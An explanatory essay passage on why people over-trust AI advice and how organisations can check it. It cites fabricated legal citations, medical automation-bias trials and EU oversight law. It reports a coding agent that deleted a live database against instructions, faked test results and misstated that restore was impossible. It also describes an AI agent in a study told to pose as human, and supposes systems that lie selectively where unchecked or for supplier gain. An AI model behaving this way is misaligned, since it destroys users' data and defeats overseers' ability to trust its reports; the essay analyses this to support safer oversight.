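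Schwartz learned that the cases were missing. He testified that when he couldn't find one, he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, because he didn't believe ChatGPT could make up a case. That could explain one missing decision, but the judge had identified six that appeared to be bogus. Schwartz's trust in ChatGPT was an extreme form of the belief that a machine knows more than its user.

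The invented airline cases were probably errors, since nobody had designed ChatGPT to produce them or stood to gain from them. Schwartz also hadn't accepted that they were false when he returned to ChatGPT in April, so his return is better evidence that trust can survive warning signs than that it persists after falsehoods are exposed. Fear of embarrassment may have contributed too. Judge Castel concluded that Schwartz had deliberately avoided confirming what he had strong reason to suspect, and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

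The case became famous, so lawyers who made the same mistake later had much less excuse. By late 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin contained several hundred decisions from around the world about material that AI had invented, many involving people without a lawyer. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers from the Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn* after one of them added citations invented by ChatGPT to court filings. Their firm had warned its staff about the risk. Manasco argued that fines and public embarrassment were not deterring lawyers enough.

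Most of these lawyers had heard about other people's false citations but hadn't yet been caught with their own. Repeat offenders are better evidence of what people do after being caught. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, also decided in July 2025, a federal judge in Florida ordered a lawyer to pay his opponents' legal fees for filing invented citations in several related cases. He had kept filing them after his opponents pointed out the problem. In the New York case *Ader v. Ader*, a lawyer accused of submitting invented citations defended himself in a brief that contained new ones.

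Even these lawyers may not have trusted the AI. The one in New York blamed colleagues he had failed to supervise, and the one in Florida blamed an assistant. If those accounts are true, one person learned about the falsehoods while another kept relying on the system, and neither necessarily went on trusting it after learning it had produced falsehoods. A busy lawyer might also expect a few false citations but gamble that nobody will check. Courts have no reason to write about lawyers who check every citation after being caught once, so the reported cases can't show how common repeat offences are.

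### The coding agent that deleted a database

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit's coding agent, which wrote and ran programs from instructions in ordinary English. He described the experience on the social network X as it happened, so his posts show fairly well what he knew at each point.

He was delighted at first. After about a week, he complained that the agent had been covering up faults with made-up data and reports and had misreported test results. He called this lying but kept using the agent. Soon afterwards, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to change anything.

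The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function himself, and it worked. Unlike Schwartz, he had checked the claim without relying on the system that made it.

Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but he soon went back to working with its agent and complained that it had ignored another instruction to leave the code alone. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced safeguards, including separating test databases from live ones. Lemkin welcomed the changes and kept using the platform.

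It is harder to tell whether the agent deceived Lemkin. Its statement about restoring the data may have been a simple mistake about what Replit's system could do. The invented test results look more like deception, because they made unfinished work appear finished. The agent could have learned this habit in training, but his posts can't show whether it did. Its claim that it had "panicked" isn't good evidence either, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its motives whether or not the account is true.

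His return to Replit may have been reasonable, since his half-built application would have been expensive to abandon and the new safeguards reduced the damage another false report could do. His behavior before the deletion is stronger evidence of over-trust. He had already caught the agent inventing results but left it able to change his only live database, when keeping a separate copy would have been far less trouble than losing the records.

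### A week of messages from an AI posing as a person

Unlike Lemkin and Schwartz, the participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) didn't know they were dealing with AI. The study simulated the stage of a romance scam in which the scammer builds trust before asking for money. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic.

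The agent split its replies into short messages, added typos and waited before answering. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human 18%, a difference of about six people. The two partners recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. Participants also reported trusting the AI more overall (p = 0.007), mainly because they felt a stronger emotional connection to it. They rated it higher on reliability too, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

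Some participants briefly suspected that this partner was an AI, often because it seemed to know so much. One found the answers so caring that they asked whether the partner was using AI to write them. The partner replied that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. The agent also forgot one person's name and introduced itself a second time, but people accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day. Gressel and colleagues report that nearly everyone who had doubts decided that the partner was human.

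Like Schwartz, these participants checked a suspicion by asking the system they suspected. But this system was designed to deceive them, and an innocent explanation was more believable. People forget names, and someone who receives a friendly message on WhatsApp usually has good reason to think a person wrote it.

When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, meaning that participants reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the oddities must have been informative. Participants had apparently noticed enough to tell the partners apart but didn't realize that one was an AI until the researchers told them, which fits Levine's truth-default theory.

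The study shows that trust can survive suspicion, but it didn't measure trust after participants learned of the deception. The app request came before the reveal, and nobody tested whether participants would follow another suggestion from the same partner afterwards. A week is also short compared with the months a real scam can last. The researchers had told participants to keep talking, whereas a real victim with doubts could have stopped replying.

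## Designing reliance on AI advice where mistakes are costly

Steven Schwartz and the people who received WhatsApp messages from an AI all tested a system they suspected by asking the system itself. An organisation that uses AI advice every day can decide in advance which answers its staff will check, what sources they will use, and what will happen when they find a falsehood. These rules take time and money, and some will also make people reject good advice. Their value depends partly on how often trained professionals follow bad advice.

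### Professionals given wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

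That average includes the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, scores on those fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger. But every physician had access to ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gap came from bad advice misleading one group and how much from good advice helping the other.

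Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

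| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers' method resembled that of the robot that gave nine good tips and then a ruinous one, but the figures don't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to these errors.

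The damage from wrong advice looks smaller when researchers compare people's answers before and after they see the advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Their performance improved overall, but wrong AI estimates led them to abandon correct estimates of their own at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because people in a hurry moved their estimates further towards the AI's.

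Most of these results concern trust before the advice was exposed as wrong, since the professionals had to spot the errors themselves. They show that an organisation can't rely on expertise or AI training to catch wrong advice.

### Wrong advice accepted and right advice refused

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from medical texts. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. The researchers did not plant any errors and never told the physicians whether CORA was right. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

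In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. Physicians refused the correct advice in 61 of these (36%). In another 48, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and physicians gave up their correct answers in 17 (35%). Although these rates were nearly equal, refusing correct advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting wrong advice, because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong.

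The best argument against simply making people more suspicious is that they may also reject correct advice. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning of melanoma can harm a patient as badly as one who accepts a false reassurance. If a notice had prevented half of the 17 harmful changes but made physicians reject correct advice 20 more times, there would have been about 11 more wrong answers. The notice would still have looked like a success if only the wrong advice that physicians accepted had been counted.

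The argument is weaker for a system that deceives, because its falsehoods may come where they do the most damage, whereas CORA's errors came wherever its sources or model failed. An organisation should therefore consider how much harm a system's mistakes do as well as how many it makes. CORA's benefit is also uncertain, because there was no comparison group of physicians who reconsidered their answers without it, and some might have corrected themselves anyway.

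Both measures need a clear denominator. The 17 harmful changes are 35% of the decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, but only 2% of all 736 decisions. A supplier could honestly quote the lower figure, and a critic the higher one.

Advice can also influence people who don't follow it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) looks for this effect by comparing critical-care physicians who saw an AI's advice with others who didn't. It counts how often each group chose the treatments the AI mentioned and how often they chose treatments close to those.

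### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every answer would remove most of the benefit of having an assistant. The simple rule given earlier assumed that a check would settle the matter. Real checks miss things, so a check is worthwhile only when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the advice is false, $d$ is the share of falsehoods that the check catches, $L$ is the loss from acting on a falsehood, and $c$ is the cost of the check.

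Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends a procedure. There is a 5% chance that the recommendation is false, a second reading of the patient's scan would catch 80% of false ones, an unnecessary procedure costs 10,000 in money and harm, and the reading costs 200. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.80 × 10,000 = 400, twice the cost, so the hospital should check. The break-even chance of a falsehood is

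$$\frac{c}{d \times L} = \frac{200}{0.80 \times 10{,}000} = 2.5\%$$

A poor check is justified only when the chance of falsehood is much higher. If staff ask the assistant to confirm its own recommendation and this catches only 10% of falsehoods, the expected benefit is 50. Asking may take only a few seconds, but it leaves most of the risk in place.

Checks also reject some good advice. If the second reading wrongly rejects 3% of sound recommendations, and each rejection also costs the patient 10,000 through delayed treatment, the expected cost is 0.95 × 0.03 × 10,000 = 285. Adding the 200 for the reading brings the total to 485, so a check that seemed worth twice its price now costs more than it saves. The hospital would need a more accurate check, or a way to resolve disagreements before anyone acts on them.

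An average error rate can mislead badly if the system deceives selectively. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations and ten are false. That 1% rate is below the break-even point for checking, so the hospital checks none of them and loses 100,000. But suppose all ten falsehoods are among 100 recommendations for a procedure that earns the assistant's supplier a fee. The chance of a falsehood in that group is 10%, and each check has an expected benefit of 800.

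| What the hospital checks | Cost of checks | Expected loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 recommendations | 200,000 | 80,000 | −120,000 |
| The 100 from which the supplier profits | 20,000 | 80,000 | +60,000 |

The hospital has to know where the conflict of interest lies. Fees are fairly easy to find out about, but a misleading habit that a system learned in training may serve no one's financial interest. Jason Lemkin's coding agent, for instance, misreported the results of its own tests. An organisation should therefore first check an assistant's statements about its own work and any recommendations that benefit its supplier. It should also check a random sample of everything else, because a system that can predict which answers people will check can lie in the others. Checking 45 of the remaining 900 recommendations would cost another 9,000.

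The rule follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't need a trial to support it, but its inputs are often guesses. Nobody knows $p$ well right after a deception is exposed. If acting on a falsehood would be irreversible, it makes sense to use the highest plausible value of $p$ until there is more evidence.

Some decisions, such as whether to brake for an ice warning or fire a missile, may leave no time to check an AI's advice. Designers have to choose beforehand what people should do with advice they can't verify. Holding fire is usually the safer default for a drone operator, though it can be disastrous if the target is about to attack.

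### Checks that the system does not control

A reference can look like an independent check even when the system chose it. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each passage CORA cited supported CORA's answer. The table shows how the physicians' choices varied with those judgements.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
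| CORA was right and the physician had been wrong | 77% took the correct advice | 34% took the correct advice |
| CORA was wrong and the physician had been right | 35% kept their correct answer | 92% kept their correct answer |

The cited passages came from real guidelines and textbooks. But a passage can be about the right disease without showing that the answer is correct, and when physicians thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they usually gave up their own answer. The bottom row includes only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so some physicians may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

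Citations remain useful, since physicians followed much more of the correct advice when they found the citations convincing. An easy improvement is to have people look up the most important facts themselves, in a source that the system neither selected nor summarised. Schwartz could have done this by searching a legal database.

The best trial of an outside check on AI advice involved 72 physicians, all trained in AI, who worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a coloured traffic light based on ratings by three language models from other families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored an average of 7.6 points higher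 than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging because the display takes only a moment to read. But the researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have caused the improvement. They also wrote the errors themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. In ordinary use, models trained on similar material may share a mistake, and the light would then be green when it should be red. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more good advice.

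Explanations from the system itself are less dependable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The drop was 11.3%, according to *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also notes that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to check. An interface can help most by letting people check the answer quickly and independently, for example by showing the original scan beside the recommendation.

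### Recording a judgement before showing the advice

Having doctors make a diagnosis before they see the AI's may seem safer for patients. Doraiswamy and Benioff recommend this order for an AI tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans. In a Duke University study that one of them took part in, the tool helped expert radiologists find these problems but also mistook harmless blurs for dangerous ones.

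Whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the clinician made little difference to accuracy in a trial with 70 clinicians. Everett, Bunning and Chen, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, report 85% accuracy when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. In both cases the AI then synthesized the two opinions, which may have made the order matter less. The trial did not deliberately include false advice, so it can't show which order better protects people from a deceptive AI.

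The study also showed that the clinician could influence the AI. The researchers had told the AI to reason independently, but it could see the clinician's diagnoses when it answered second. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses then matched the AI's in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same problem with deliberately misleading input. If the AI repeats a clinician's opinion, the clinician may mistake it for independent confirmation. The software should therefore save the clinician's answer but hide it from the AI until the AI has given its own.

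Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's advice creates a record of who was right beforehand. Without that record, nobody can count the times people accepted wrong advice or refused right advice. I think this is the stronger reason for doing it, because writing down an answer first doesn't prevent over-reliance. The physicians who used CORA wrote down their answers first and still gave up 17 correct ones.

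Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think. Raees and Papangelis found that such steps generally helped people rely on AI more appropriately. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce the effect of biased AI recommendations on judgements of how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent.

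*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the steps that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. If a hospital required a written diagnosis before every minor alert, staff would soon type anything to get past the box. The hospital could require it only for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, and for a random sample of others so that it could still measure reliance.

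### Feedback and cases with known answers

Telling people quickly whether the advice was right has the best experimental support of any measure here, since it made students much less likely to follow a chatbot that was always wrong. Those students learned the answer within minutes, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and a lawyer may never learn why he lost a case. Even with quick feedback, people are slow to discover rare falsehoods. If 5% of a system's answers are false, someone who gets feedback on 20 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no falsehood.

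When outcomes take a long time to appear, an organisation can have staff practise on old cases whose answers it already knows. Staff would record their own judgement, see the AI's advice, make a decision, and learn the correct answer straight away. Some of the advice should be wrong and some right, so that the exercise shows both when staff accept bad advice and when they reject good advice. At five minutes a case, 20 cases would take each person less than two hours. Staff should also know roughly how often the real system is wrong, because practising on cases where half the advice is false could make them too suspicious of a system that is right 95% of the time.

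The evidence for such exercises in professional work is indirect. It comes mainly from the feedback experiments, whose participants were students and other adults with no special training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of decisions in breast imaging, found that residents with more radiological training were much less susceptible to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. But only about 20 residents took part, and years of medical training are hardly comparable to an afternoon of test cases. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of AI training did not prevent a large effect, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training made the effect smaller.

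Cases with known answers can also test the AI directly, but an AI that deceives selectively could still get a perfect score. If it lies only when its supplier earns a fee, it will not lie in any of a hundred test cases without a fee. The test cases should therefore include the conflicts of interest that arise in real work, and neither the supplier nor the AI should be able to tell that they are tests.

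### Notices and apologies

When staff discover a falsehood, the people who relied on the system need to know which other answers to doubt. A useful notice would state what was false, which decisions it affected, who stood to gain and what investigators know about the cause. It would also state whether the falsehood was an error or a deception, or that this is undetermined. A notice might read, "The assistant recommended a scan for 14 patients who did not need one. The supplier earns a fee for each scan. We have not determined whether this was an error or a deception."

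People who learn that a system has deceived them have reason to doubt it wherever the same goal could influence its advice, not just on similar questions, as they would after an error. Learning about motives changed people's judgement in both the military game and the experiment that exposed an AI agent's tactics. But neither experiment tested incident notices or professionals who had to use the same system the next day, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

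The supplier should not decide alone whether a falsehood was an error or a deception, because it profits if customers think every falsehood is an error. The normal label should be "undetermined" until someone has examined the logs and, if possible, reproduced the falsehood. A chatbot's own account of why it gave a false answer is not enough to change the label. Small errors with obvious causes don't need an investigation, because investigations are slow and expensive, and a mistaken charge of deception could drive people away from a useful tool.

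General warnings about AI error are easier to give than notices about specific falsehoods. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified fictional tissue samples with a biased AI, and concludes that such warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. A specific notice gives people more to act on, because it identifies which answers to check.

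Organisations should treat a system's apologies with more caution. A bare apology repaired trust best in the driving experiment, but it was no evidence that the assistant's next warning would be true. If a supplier wants its system to apologise, the message should also give the results of tests since the repair, or say that nobody has tested the repaired system yet. The supplier might lose some goodwill by doing this. An organisation should never restore a system to its old role because staff's trust ratings have recovered.

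### Suspending a system and restoring it

An organisation that switched off every assistant after one falsehood would lose a lot of good advice. If CORA's benefit was real, withdrawing it would mean about 12 more wrong answers per 100 questions. But carrying on as before gives a deceptive system more chances to deceive. An organisation can often avoid both problems by narrowing the system's role. In the hospital example, the assistant could go on summarising records and flagging drug interactions that a pharmacist checks anyway, but could no longer recommend procedures that its supplier profits from.

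Suspending the system completely makes sense if nobody can tell where its falsehoods will occur, if staff cannot independently check its advice, or if one more falsehood could kill someone and working without the system is safer. Working without it may not be safer, because removing a sepsis alarm without replacing it could also kill patients.

| Cause of the falsehood | Role in the meantime | What should come before restoration |
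|---|---|---|
| Error with a known cause | Stop using the advice on questions that the fault affects | A repair, and correct answers on fresh cases of that kind |
| Deception | Stop using the advice wherever the same goal could apply, and check a sample of the rest | Removal of the incentive or trained habit, and hidden tests by someone other than the supplier |
| Undetermined | Treat as deception where the loss would be large, and as error elsewhere | A confirmed cause, or a longer run of hidden tests |

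These rules follow from the different ways errors and lies recur. No trial has shown that the rules save lives or money. An organisation that adopts them should record the harm from missing advice as well as from false advice.

The checking rule can give a rough idea of how much evidence restoration needs. In the hospital example, checks stopped being worthwhile when the chance of a falsehood fell below 2.5%. A check that catches 80% of falsehoods would detect one in 2% of answers at that rate. The hospital therefore needs enough clean checks to make such a rate unlikely:

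$$(1 - 0.02)^n < 0.05$$

The smallest $n$ that satisfies this is 149. If 149 checks in a row find nothing, the hospital can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 2.5%, because a system with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. At 200 a check, this costs about 30,000. Ten good answers are weak evidence, since a system that lied a tenth of the time would have a 43% chance of passing ten such checks.

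All 149 answers must concern the questions on which the system might lie. If possible, they should come from real work, with staff deciding before they see the advice so that a falsehood can't hurt anyone. The result assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. If a check finds a falsehood, someone has to find the cause before the supplier restarts the count, because a bad system will eventually pass by luck if it gets enough attempts. A substantial update to the model should also trigger new tests, since the earlier record may no longer apply.

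### The duty of human oversight in European law

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable the people in charge of oversight to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls "automation bias". These people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

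For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 80% of false matches and they judge independently, together they catch 96%. They would catch fewer if both saw the system's confident answer first, or if the second person trusted the first.

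The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Those in listed areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Those that are, or are safety components of, products under EU product safety law | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

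The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products in the second row. A system put on the market before its compliance date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the same regulation also relaxed a staff training duty, so organisations must now support the development of employees' AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

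Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act is wrong to place the duty to make people aware of automation bias on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system controls workload, training and time pressure, which also affect over-reliance. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to competent people, but Article 14 doesn't require it to make them aware of the bias.

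Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as mere notification, and argue that the law should demand measures that make over-reliance less likely. The Pakistani trial supports their argument, since its trained physicians still did much worse with flawed advice. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider could protect itself by encouraging people to doubt everything. Organisations and the people affected by their decisions would then suffer when good advice was rejected.

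The duty will be hard to enforce, because one wrong decision isn't enough to show that a person relied too much on the system, and for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer. An inspector would need a series of decisions with known outcomes and a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice.
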